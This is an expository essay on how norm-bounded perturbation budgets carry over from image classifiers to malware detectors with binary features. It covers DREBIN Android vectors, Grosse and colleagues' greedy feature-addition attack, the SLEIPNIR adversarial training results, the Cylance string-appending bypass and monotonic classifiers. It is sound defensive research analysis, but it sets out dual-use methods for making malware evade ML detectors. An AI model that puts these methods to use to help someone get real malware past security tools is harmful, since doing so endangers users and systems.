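# Perturbation budgets for software: how norm-bounded threat models apply to malware detectors with discrete features

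## What a perturbation budget is, and what the norms mean for zeros and ones

A machine-learning malware detector is a classifier, a function that takes a description of a program and labels the program malicious or benign. Engineers train it on a large collection of programs whose labels they already know, then run it on new ones. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious program until the trained detector labels it benign, without altering the detector itself. An adversarial example is an input built to make a classifier err. Interest in these inputs grew sharply after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make a neural network mislabel a photograph, and much of the field's vocabulary still comes from work on photographs.

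An attacker with no restrictions can always evade a detector, if necessary by rewriting the detector itself. Work on evasion therefore starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add the scientific reason that, without a threat model, no experiment could contradict the claim that a defence works. The limit on what the attacker can change is usually a maximum distance from the original input. If x is the original input and x′ is the attacker's version, the difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size δ may have, and the epsilon-ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x.

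The distance is nearly always one of four norms. Take a perturbation of four numbers, δ = (3, 0, −4, 0):

- L0 counts the values that changed, here 2.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, here 3 + 4 = 7.
- L2 is the straight-line length of the change, here √(9 + 16) = 5.
- L∞ is the largest single change, here 4.

The choice of norm greatly affects what the attacker can do. A small L∞ budget lets every pixel of an image change a little, while a small L0 budget lets a few pixels change completely and keeps the rest fixed. L0 is called a norm but strictly isn't one, because doubling every change doubles a norm but leaves L0 unchanged.

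### Searching the ball, and training against the search

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how a tiny perturbation budget can be enough to cause a misclassification, starting with linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, so changing each value by δᵢ changes the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Under an L∞ budget, the most damaging perturbation moves every value by the full ε in the direction that pushes the score toward the wrong class. The score then moves by ε·m·n, where n is the number of values and m is the average absolute weight. With 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.007, the score moves by 105, although no pixel value changes by more than 0.7% of its range.

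Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues judged them close enough for the same reasoning to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the loss L, the measure of error that training drives down, computes how it changes with each input value, and makes one full-sized step uphill:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this single step with ε = 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

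Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the iterated form. It makes many short steps of length α, and whenever a step leaves the ball, a projection Π brings the point back to the nearest place inside:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Let S be the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The defender looks for

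min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the worst point in the ball. The outer minimum is the defender's: choose parameters for which even the worst point does little harm. Adversarial training is the practical version, in which the defender runs an attack such as PGD on the training examples and fits the network to what comes out. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, and 46% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, against the strongest attacks they tried. Since PGD is a search, its failure to find an error is evidence of robustness and falls short of a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation in S changes the label. Even a certificate covers S and nothing outside it.

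### Two jobs for one number

For photographs, ε does two jobs, and one number serves for both, so it is easy to miss that they are different.

The budget's first job is to stand in for the judgment that a person still sees the same thing. People decide what a picture shows, so if x′ looks the same as a picture x of a cat, its correct label is also "cat" and any other output is an error. Researchers can therefore identify errors on a million altered images without looking at one. Carlini and colleagues explicitly assume that small changes under the chosen distance do not alter the true class. Mądry and colleagues chose S to capture perceptual similarity, and *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) gives imperceptibility as the original reason for keeping the ball small. Goodfellow and colleagues argued more physically that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255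 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that precision. The stand-in fails as the ball grows. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) says a larger ε brings more successful attacks and potentially a more visible difference. Human perception therefore limits ε, but only roughly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which uses the L0, L2 and L∞ distances, notes that no distance measures human perception perfectly.

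A perturbation budget also gives researchers a common standard for comparing defences. When every research group tests against the same norm ball, their results are comparable, and others can disprove a claim of robustness. Carlini and colleagues apply this strictly: if a defence is claimed to withstand L2 perturbations up to 1.5, an attack that uses another norm may be useful research but does not break the defence. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark for defences, uses threat models of this kind. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compares two ways to measure robustness: researchers can fix the budget and count how often an attack succeeds within it, or they can look for the smallest perturbation that works and report its size. Neither requires ε to mean anything to a human observer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, still includes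 the norm and radius in what "robust" means, while acknowledging that its norms model perception imperfectly but make the threat model explicit.

Human perception cannot set the perturbation budget for a program, because the user never inspects the list of system calls that an app could make. An attacker does not mind if that list looks different, as long as the changed program still runs and still does its harm. Carlini and colleagues make the same exception for malware, where they say a perturbation may not need to be small at all.

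### From a file to a row of zeros and ones

An app has to be turned into numbers before a classifier can process it. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, write this step as a mapping ψ from the problem space, the set of real objects such as Android apps or Windows programs, to the feature space, the set of vectors that the classifier takes as input. In the simplest case, each position in the vector answers one yes/no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, used questions such as whether an Android app makes a particular system call, uses a particular piece of hardware or has access to the internet. Such binary feature vectors are long and mostly zeros. DREBIN, the collection of more than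 120,000 Android apps that they used, yields roughly 550,000 features, of which a single app has very few. Their attack had a budget of twenty added features.

The mapping ψ is easy to compute for a given app, but no general formula converts a vector back into an app, and some vectors may not correspond to any working program. A norm measures distance between vectors, so it doesn't show whether such a program exists.

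The norms themselves become very simple on binary vectors. Each position of x and x′ is 0 or 1, so each position of δ = x′ − x is −1, 0 or 1. For these three values, |δᵢ| and δᵢ² are the same number: 1 if the feature changed and 0 if it did not. Adding over all positions gives

‖δ‖₀ = ‖δ‖₁ = ‖δ‖₂² = d

where d is the number of flipped features. This is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two equally long vectors differ. The L2 norm is then √d. The L∞ norm is 0 if nothing changed and 1 otherwise, however much changed.

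| Features flipped | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

So three of the four norms, L0, L1 and L2, depend only on the number of flipped features, but L2 is the square root of that number. Suppose a detector uses 10,000 binary features. With an L0 or L1 budget of 3, the attacker can flip up to 3 features and reach the original vector, 10,000 vectors at distance one, 49,995,000 at distance two and 166,616,670,000 at distance three, about 1.67 × 10¹¹ in all. An L2 budget of 3 allows up to 9 flips, because √9 = 3, and the ball holds about 2.7 × 10³⁰ vectors. In general, an L2 budget of ε allows up to ε² flips, rounded down to a whole number. Anyone comparing two defences that both report "ε = 3" therefore has to check which norm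 each of them used.

The L∞ norm works much worse. Below ε = 1 the ball contains only the original program, because a feature cannot change by a fraction. The inner maximum of the min-max objective then has a single candidate, δ = 0, and adversarial training is the same as ordinary training. At ε = 1 or above the ball contains every possible vector, here 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them, including those of all the benign programs. The only detector that is robust on malware is then one that calls everything malicious. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, point out that L∞ equals 1 after any change and choose L0 for that reason, as Carlini and colleagues also suggest for binary features.

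L∞ worked on MNIST, whose digits are also close to binary. Goodfellow and colleagues note in a footnote that each pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink, which is why they thought a budget as large as 0.25 was fair. But a pixel can still take the value 0.25 and leave a valid image, whereas a program either has a feature or lacks it. Gradient attacks on binary vectors therefore need a rounding step, and rounding to the nearest whole number after a single FGSM step of less than 0.5 restores the original vector.

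Changing the norm also removes part of the explanation for why small perturbations are so effective. Under an L∞ budget, the damage to a linear classifier grows with n because every value contributes a little. Under a budget of k flips, the damage is at most the sum of the k most useful weights. Adding a million features of ordinary weight doesn't increase that sum, so the damage depends on whether the detector relies heavily on a few features that the attacker can flip.

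### Attackers with costs

Security researchers had been modelling evasion for a decade before the epsilon-ball became standard, starting with the attacker's costs and gains. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assigns a cost to changing each feature from one value to another, and a gain to getting a malicious item past the filter. The attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that flips the label, and gives up if that cost exceeds the gain. In the paper's spam experiment, each feature recorded whether a word was present in the email, and the spammer could only add words. Each added word cost 1 and a delivered spam message was worth 20, so the spammer would add at most 20 words. In a second version each added character cost 0.1, so the same gain allowed up to 200 characters.

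With unit costs, this attacker does move within a ball of radius 20, as in a norm-bounded threat model. But the radius follows from the attacker's costs and payoff, so someone who disagrees with it can dispute the costs. A standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it, while a filter that anticipated the attack missed 93. That recovery is a best case, since Dalvi and colleagues assumed that both sides knew each other's costs exactly.

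In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier and let them send it test messages. A cost function measures how far a message departs from the one the attacker prefers, with a separate weight for each feature. Removing the product's name from an advertisement, for example, has a higher cost than removing most other words. Lowd and Meek set no limit on the total cost and studied the minimum cost of getting a message past the filter. If all features are binary and all weights are 1, this minimum is the Hamming distance to the nearest message the filter accepts. They proved that for linear classifiers an attacker can find an accepted message at no more than twice the minimum cost with a manageable number of queries.

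Biggio, Corona and colleagues applied the same thinking to PDF malware in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), first presented in 2013. Their features were counts of how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a PDF file. They only let the counts increase, because adding an embedded object is easy but removing one tends to corrupt the file. They also set a maximum L1 distance, which represented the attacker's effort, and varied it from 0 to 50 added keywords. (The norms differ for counts too: adding ten copies of one keyword gives an L1 distance of 10 and an L0 distance of 1.) They then plotted missed malware against this budget, which gives a budget curve. With false alarms held at 0.5%, a linear classifier missed almost all the malware after 5 to 10 additions.

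Their neural networks at first looked much more robust. But the curve stayed low because the search had stalled in regions where the network's output hardly changed. It rose when they added a term steering the search towards ordinary PDF files. A low curve can mean either a strong detector or a weak search. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) lists distance constraints for attacks on both images and malware detectors.

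### The objection to small-norm rules

Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected to the epsilon-ball as a model of security. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same game, in which the attacker receives a random example from the data, may move it by at most ε in some norm, and wins if the model mislabels the result. They found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, since someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over.

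They also doubted that norms measure how noticeable a change is. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable but, for most images, large in every norm. They tested the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its L∞ ball of radius 0.3, by letting the attacker redraw the background freely as long as the digit stayed intact. The defence's accuracy fell to 0%. A ball large enough to include these perturbations would also have included pictures of other digits, so no value of ε could have described this attacker.

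Malware is one of their main cases. They group it with spam, as an attack that can use any input that still delivers its payload. They find it implausible that malware authors would start from a random sample and limit themselves to a few changes in the defender's feature space. A malware author controls the whole file and can rewrite it in a vast number of ways without breaking it.

For programs, this seems to be a decisive objection to the first use of ε. The second use holds up better. Gilmer and colleagues recount that Goodfellow meant the norm-bounded game as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and they complain that its solutions have not carried over to other threat models. A year later Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, accepted that the norm-bounded model is highly limited but defended it on other grounds, arguing that a classifier that fails inside a small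 ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. *RobustBench* expresses the same idea with the phrase "necessary but not sufficient".

A norm ball is a good model of an attacker's options for photographs, since practically every point in it is an image that somebody could submit. It is a shakier model for programs. The Hamming ball of radius 3 around a program's feature vector may contain vectors that no working program produces, and nobody can exploit a detector that errs only on those. A rewrite that keeps the program working may also flip hundreds of features, which puts it far outside the ball. Robustness in a small ball is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for resisting real attacks, and the size of the mismatch in either direction depends on the detector and the file format.

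Gilmer and colleagues allow that an imperfect malware classifier may still be worth running if it uses features that are hard for the attacker to alter. On that reading, a budget of k features is a claim about how hard the features are to change, much as it was for Dalvi's spammer, and whoever sets k should explain why changing one more feature would be too hard.

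## Android apps in 2016: a budget of twenty added features

In 2016 Grosse and colleagues applied the norm-bounded threat model, which had been used for photographs, to Android apps. They justified the size of their budget by how many features an app usually has, which depends on what counts as a feature.

### What a DREBIN vector records

The name DREBIN covers both a malware detector and the collection of apps its designers assembled to test it. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, wanted a detector light enough for a phone, so they designed it to inspect an app's file without running the app. It reads the compiled code and the manifest, a file in every Android app that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. From these it collects strings in eight categories, and each distinct string in the whole collection becomes one yes/no position in the vector.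 Grosse and colleagues give these counts:

| Category | Source | Distinct features |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | manifest | 4,513 |
| Requested permissions | manifest | 3,812 |
| App components | manifest | 218,951 |
| Intents | manifest | 6,379 |
| Restricted API calls | code | 733 |
| Used permissions | code | 70 |
| Suspicious API calls | code | 315 |
| Network addresses | code | 310,447 |

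App components are the names that developers give to an app's screens, background services and similar parts. An intent is a message that an app can listen for, such as the one sent when the phone finishes starting up, which malware often uses to launch itself. A restricted API call is a call to a system function that requires a permission.

The full vector has 545,333 positions (113 more than the sum of the eight rows). About 97% are component names or network addresses, and most of the addresses each occur in only one app. When Grosse and colleagues filtered out rare features, 177,438 remained at the mildest setting and 44,942 at the strictest. The vector's length therefore depends largely on how many different names developers happened to choose.

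The collection holds 129,013 apps, of which 123,453 are benign and 5,560 malicious. A detector that labeled every app benign would be 95.7% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of performance. The detector that Arp and colleagues built adds up one learned weight for each feature present and flags the app if the total passes a threshold. It caught 94% of the malware and falsely flagged 1% of benign apps. Grosse and colleagues instead trained neural networks, the standard one having two hidden layers of 200 units each. Trained on batches containing 30% malware, it missed 9.7% of malicious apps and flagged 1.3% of benign ones.

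### What the attacker may change

Since L∞ cannot tell one flipped feature from a thousand, Grosse and colleagues bounded the L1 norm instead.

Two further rules are meant to keep the malware working. The attacker may only add features, since removing one could disable part of the app, and the added features must come from the manifest. The researchers argue that a new manifest entry takes one line and does not interfere with the rest of the app, whereas changes to the code would need more care. The attacker can therefore choose from 233,655 features, about 43% of the total. The researchers ran the attack on the extracted vectors and did not report rebuilding any apps, so the claim that the altered malware still works rests on their argument about manifest entries.

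One added line doesn't always change exactly one feature. Arp and colleagues compute the "used permissions" category by matching the API calls in the code against the permissions in the manifest. If the code already contains a call that needs a missing permission, requesting that permission can switch on two features, one for the requested permission and one for the used permission. The second is a side-effect feature, one that changes only because the attacker can't make the intended change without it. An attack that changes only the first produces a vector that no real app would have.

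The search is greedy and assumes full access to the network. In each round, it computes how the network's output would respond to each feature, picks the absent manifest feature that pushes the output most strongly towards "benign", and sets it to 1. It stops when the label flips, the budget runs out, or no remaining addition appears to help.

The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a binary feature jumps from 0 to 1, so the gradient only estimates the effect of adding a feature. The search also covers very few of the possible combinations, since there are about 10⁸⁹ ways to choose 20 features from 233,655 and the procedure takes at most 20 steps. Its success rate is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker who can add 20 features could achieve.

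### Where the number twenty comes from

Grosse and colleagues chose k = 20 because, they say, an app of average size stays within the middle quartiles after 20 additions. The middle quartiles are the range that contains the middle half of the apps. Their own statistics on the number of features per app allow a check:

| | First quartile | Mean | Third quartile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All apps | 23 | 48 | 61 | 9,661 |
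| Malicious apps | 35 | 62 | 83 | 666 |

Adding 20 features to an average malicious app raises its count from 62 to 82, just below the third quartile of 83. Across all apps, an average app goes from 48 to 68, which is above the third quartile of 61. Setting the budget to the gap between the average and the third quartile would allow 21 added features for malware and 13 for all apps.

If the aim is that an altered app should not stand out, it should be compared with the apps a detector normally sees, nearly all of which are benign, rather than with the malware row. This holds even though the attacker only alters malware. The average malicious app, with 62 features, is outside the middle half of the apps a detector normally sees before the attacker adds anything. The rule also describes an average app, while the budget applies to every app. Twenty additions take a malicious app at the first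 quartile from 35 features to 55, an increase of 57%, but add only 3% to the one with 666.

It isn't clear why the quartiles should matter. The detector does not reject apps for having many features, and the app with 9,661 must be benign, since no malicious one has more than 666. The attacker's effort doesn't explain the limit either. If each addition is one harmless line in the manifest, the twenty-first takes no more effort than the twentieth. The limit is the same as for Dalvi's spammer, but without a calculation of costs and gains to justify it. It looks more like a substitute for imperceptibility, borrowed from image recognition, where people look at the inputs.

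Whether 20 added features is a small change depends on what it is compared with. It is about 0.004% of the 545,333 positions, the same share as five or six values in an image with 150,000, but 32% of the number of features in an average malicious app. If the attacker could add features of any kind, 48 additions would give a malicious app every feature of an average-sized benign one, and 20 would give it about two fifths of them.

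Twenty additions increase an app's roughly 62 features by about a third, which is more informative for judging the attack than their share of the half a million possible features. The detector of Arp and colleagues adds up the weights of the features present, so the attack adds 20 weights, chosen for their effect, to a sum of about 62. The features that stay at zero matter only as options for the attacker to choose from. A neural network is not a plain sum, but its first layer combines the features in the same way.

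### How often twenty additions were enough

Grosse and colleagues attacked 35 networks that differed in the number and size of their layers and in the share of malware in their training batches. The attack success rate, meaning the share of correctly detected malware that the network labelled benign after the attack, ranged from 35.3% to 84.1% and fell between 60% and 80% for 25 of the networks. (Their text gives "at least 50%" as the lower end, but three networks in their results are below that.) The average number of added features ranged from 10.5 to 17.8 and was highest for the networks that were hardest to fool.

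The attack succeeded least on a network with layers of 200 and 10 units, where the average was 17.8 added features out of a permitted 20. The limit was evidently stopping many attempts, so a slightly larger budget might have raised the success rate considerably. Grosse and colleagues tested no other value of k, so their results don't show whether a network resists the attack or would fail at 25 additions.

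The attack's success rate also varied widely between networks compared with any effect Grosse and colleagues later found for a defence. It was 69.6%, 55.9% and 84.1% against three networks that each had two layers of 10 units and differed only in the share of malware in training. The researchers found no rule linking architecture to resistance. They thought a higher share of malware generally made networks more resistant, with exceptions that include the network with the 84.1% rate.

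### Three defences at the same budget

They then tried to harden the standard network, again allowing the attacker 20 additions.

Feature reduction means training on fewer features, in the hope of leaving the attacker fewer to change. It mostly made the network easier to attack. Attacks succeeded up to 99% of the time against a network trained only on manifest features, which are exactly the features the attacker could add, compared with about 62% against the ordinary network. Keeping only the features most informative about the label didn't help either. With up to 1,600 of them, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time and needed about 12.5 additions on average, down from 15. The paper's explanation is that each feature carries more weight when there are fewer of them. Feature reduction also makes the same budget k a larger share of the vector. Twenty additions are 0.004% of the full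 vector but 2% of a vector with 1,000 features.

Distillation trains a second network on the first network's output probabilities instead of the plain labels, which tends to smooth the second network's responses. In the best case, it lowered the attack's success rate from about 64% to 38.5%. But the distilled networks missed considerably more malware even without an attack, and their accuracy of 93% to 95% was below what a detector would score by calling every app benign. On images, the same defence had cut the attack's success rate to around 5%.

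Retraining is an early, single-round form of adversarial training. Grosse and colleagues generated 20, 100 or 250 attacked apps, labelled them malicious and trained the network a little longer. In one configuration, 100 extra examples lowered the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%, while 250 raised it to 79%. They concluded that retraining helps with the right number of examples. The evidence for this is thin, because their main results give a 63% success rate against an undefended network of the same shape and training mix. That is ten points below the 73% baseline, a larger difference than the six-point gain from retraining.

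Podschwadt and Takabi repeated the attack in 2019 with a limit of 25 changes. To save memory, they cut the DREBIN vector to 500 features, so the limit was 5% of the vector, over a thousand times the share that Grosse and colleagues allowed. The attack still did worse, evading detection 33% of the time, including the 5.6% of malware that the network missed without any attack. It changed only 1.89 features on average, so the limit of 25 can seldom have stopped the search. More likely, the search ran out of additions that seemed to help. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that feature selection left the attack fewer useful features to change, which is the opposite of what Grosse and colleagues found. The two studies used different networks and selection methods, so they don't settle whether feature selection makes the attack harder.

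Another attack, MalGAN, uses a neural network to generate the altered vectors and has no limit on the number of changes. It changed 227 of the 500 features on average, but none of the altered apps evaded the detector. Large perturbations can fail if they go in the wrong direction, which is a reason to be careful about using budgets to measure an attack's strength.

Podschwadt and Takabi compared defences on a much smaller collection of 398 apps described by 330 permission features, with only about 50 malicious apps in the test set. The greedy attack succeeded every time against both the undefended and the distilled networks. On the DREBIN features, their distilled network flagged every benign app, so there was no working detector to evade. Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate to 27.5%, but an attack that removed suspicious features instead of adding harmless ones still succeeded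 every time. Removal lies outside the additions-only threat model, and Podschwadt and Takabi consider it much harder to carry out in a working app, but the result shows that the protection was largely limited to the kind of change used in training.

### What later studies allowed

Budgets on Android vectors have since grown. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe their winning entry in a 2025 competition for robust Android malware detectors. The competition tested each detector with 25, 50 and 100 of 1,461,078 features changed, and ranked detectors by the share of malware they still detected at 100 changes. DeepTrust detected 78% of unaltered malware, 43% at 25 changes, 34% at 50 and 20% at 100. The original DREBIN detector fell from 77% on unaltered malware to 0.5% at 25 changes. One of DeepTrust's component networks, tested alone, detected more than the full system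 at 25 changes (47% against 43%) but less at 50 (27% against 34%). That network raised too many false alarms to qualify for the competition.

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how many features it may change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) reports an attack on one Android defence that succeeded 36% of the time with fewer than 10 changed features and 95% of the time with no limit.

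Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, used vectors of 16,978 binary features. The attacker can add 50 or 100 features from a pool of 200, or 200 or 500 features from a pool of 1,000. Their attacker doesn't have the defender's model, so it trains a stand-in on a tenth of the defender's data and looks for a single set of additions to use on all malware. With a neural network as the stand-in, the success rates were 72.1% for 50 additions and 74.3% for 100 from the smaller pool, and 98.3% for 200 and 98.9% for 500 from the larger one. The largest gain came with the move to the larger pool. The budget also doubled at that step, from 100 to 200, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects, but the size of the pool seems to have mattered more than the number of additions.

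Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, set the budget in inserted pieces of code, up to 100 per app, and each piece can switch on several features. In their data, the median app from 2021 to 2024 has 199 DREBIN-style strings, so 20 additions would now be about 10% of a typical app. But most detectors in their comparison use a vocabulary of only 10,000 strings, which covers a median of 27% of an app's strings over the test period.

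Image-style budgets remain in use. In *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations*, Irawan and Atmajaya (2026) applied an L∞ limit of 0.10 to static features from about 100,000 Android apps. They reported that F1, a score combining detection and false alarms, fell by 68% to 84%. If those features are zeros and ones, no real app other than the original lies within that limit.

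| Study | Budget | Features in the vector | Largest budget as share of vector | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 20 added manifest features | 545,333 | 0.004% | average app stays in the middle quartiles |
| Podschwadt and Takabi | 25 changed features | 500 | 5% | none stated |
| Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues | 25, 50 or 100 changed features | 1,461,078 | 0.007% | competition rules |
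| Yang and colleagues | 50 or 100 additions from a pool of 200; 200 or 500 from a pool of 1,000 | 16,978 | 2.9% | attacker has limited resources |
| Herzog and colleagues | up to 100 inserted pieces of code | 10,000 in most detectors | varies with the pieces | deliberately heavy stress test |

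## Windows programs and additions without limit

The attacks on Android vectors limited the number of added features, to 20 or 100 for example, but the reasons for the limit were weak. An attacker who can add one harmless feature can usually add a thousand. Some researchers have therefore dropped the limit and let the attacker add any number of features but remove none.

In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber published an attack of this kind on CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that uses machine learning to score files. They appended many harmless text strings to malware, which moved the product's score far enough towards benign to let the malware through. Microsoft traces the strings to a computer game. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the attack worked on all of the top ten malware for May 2019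 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The product's owner, BlackBerry (2019), replied three days later that the technique was not a universal bypass and affected only one anti-malware component, in certain circumstances. It said it had already fixed the cloud-based scoring.

### A limit on direction

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, built this attacker into the training of a detector, in a framework they named SLEIPNIR. They described each Windows executable by the system functions it calls. Their collection contained 22,761 different functions, so each program became a vector of 22,761 zeros and ones. Like Grosse and colleagues, they let the attacker add features but not remove them, so the attacker may use any vector that keeps every feature of the original:

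S(x) = { x′ in {0,1}ᵐ : x′ᵢ = 1 wherever xᵢ = 1 }

Here m is the number of features. Features already present are fixed and each absent one can be added or left out, so a program with n features present has 2^(m − n) allowed vectors, including the original. With m = 10 and four features present, that is 2⁶ = 64.

A Hamming ball of radius 3 around the same program contains 176 vectors. Of these, 134 remove at least one feature, so only 42 are in the additions-only set. The other 22 vectors in the additions-only set add four or more features, so they lie outside the ball. Neither set contains the other, and no radius would make them equal.

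For an executable that calls 100 of the 22,761 functions, the number of allowed vectors has more than 6,800 digits. The set is still much smaller than the L∞ ball of radius 1, so a detector can be robust to additions without labeling everything malicious. In Dalvi's spammer model, additions cost nothing and removals cost more than any possible gain.

### Rounding gradient steps

Al-Dujaili and colleagues kept the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues and used S(x) as the attacker's set. The inner maximum is then the highest loss of any allowed vector. There are too many vectors to check them all, so the researchers adapted gradient methods in four ways to search for one with high loss.

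Two of the methods let features take fractional values during the search. They start from the original vector and take 50 steps of 0.02, moving each feature up or down according to the sign of its gradient and keeping it between 0 and 1. An absent feature can thus travel all the way from 0 to 1, which avoids the problem that a single small step rounds back to the original. The methods differ in how they return to zeros and ones:

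- **Deterministic rounding** compares every value with the same threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a feature that ended at 0.6 becomes 1 and a feature that ended at 0.4 becomes 0.
- **Randomized rounding** draws a separate threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature. A feature that ended at 0.6 becomes 1 with a probability of 60%, so repeated searches from the same program can reach different vectors.

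In both cases the algorithm then switches the program's original features back on. It keeps the new vector only if its loss is higher than the original's.

The other two methods move directly between binary vectors. *Bit gradient ascent* turns on every absent feature whose partial derivative is at least ‖∇L‖₂/√m, the root-mean-square of all the partial derivatives. It repeats this for 50 steps and keeps the highest-loss vector it found. *Bit coordinate ascent* changes only the feature with the largest derivative at each step. With 50 steps it can add at most 50 features, so it has a budget even though the threat model sets none.

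The researchers collected 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign executables, held some back for validation and testing, and trained six versions of a neural network on the rest. They trained one version normally, four with the methods above, and one with the greedy attack of Grosse and colleagues. They ran every attack against every version. The table gives the percentage of malware that each network labelled benign, including malware it missed without any attack.

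| Training | No attack | Deterministic rounding | Randomized rounding | Bit gradient | Bit coordinate | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Deterministic rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Randomized rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Bit gradient | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| Bit coordinate | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
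| Grosse and colleagues | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Each network resists the attack it was trained on. The network trained with bit coordinate ascent missed 7.9% of malware under that attack and 99.5% under either rounding attack, so testing it only against its own attack would have made it look robust. The limit of 50 additions may not be the only reason for this gap. As the paper defines the method, it includes removals in its search for the largest derivative, then cancels any removal of an original feature. If the most damaging change is such a removal, the search repeats the same cancelled step until it has no steps left. This would also explain why the ordinary network missed only 41.7% of malware under this attack.

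Randomized rounding did best, with a worst-case evasion rate of 35.0%. Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute this to variety, since the method showed the network about four times as many distinct malware vectors as ordinary training did. But four vectors per program is a tiny fraction of a set whose size has thousands of digits. The low evasion rates are evidence of robustness only to these five attacks, and later attacks on Android detectors defeated models trained with rounding.

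The ordinary network was 91.9% accurate and flagged 8.2% of benign files. With randomized rounding, accuracy was almost the same at 91.3%, but the network flagged 11.8% of benign files. Adding features to malware can make it look like a benign program, so a network that learns to flag the altered malware will also flag some benign programs that resemble it.

### Scores that can only rise

A detector can avoid the search entirely if its score never falls when a feature is added. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) define a classifier as monotonic if its score f satisfies f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′, where x ≤ x′ means that no feature is lower in x′ than in x. Suppose such a detector flags every program whose score is at least τ, and that it flags x. Then f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ τ for every x′ ≥ x, so the detector flags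 x′ too.

1. The attacker only adds features, so x ≤ x′.
2. The score is monotonic, so f(x′) ≥ f(x).
3. The detector flagged x, so f(x) ≥ τ. Therefore f(x′) ≥ τ, and the detector flags x′ too.

The argument does not depend on the number of added features, so the guarantee holds however many are added. It is a certificate for the whole set S(x) and needs no computation for individual files. It also holds against an attacker who knows everything about the detector.

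A linear classifier is monotonic as long as no weight is negative, since adding features changes the score by the sum of their weights. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues enforce this in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) by resetting negative weights to zero after every training update. A neural network is also monotonic if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease, because a chain of non-decreasing functions is non-decreasing.

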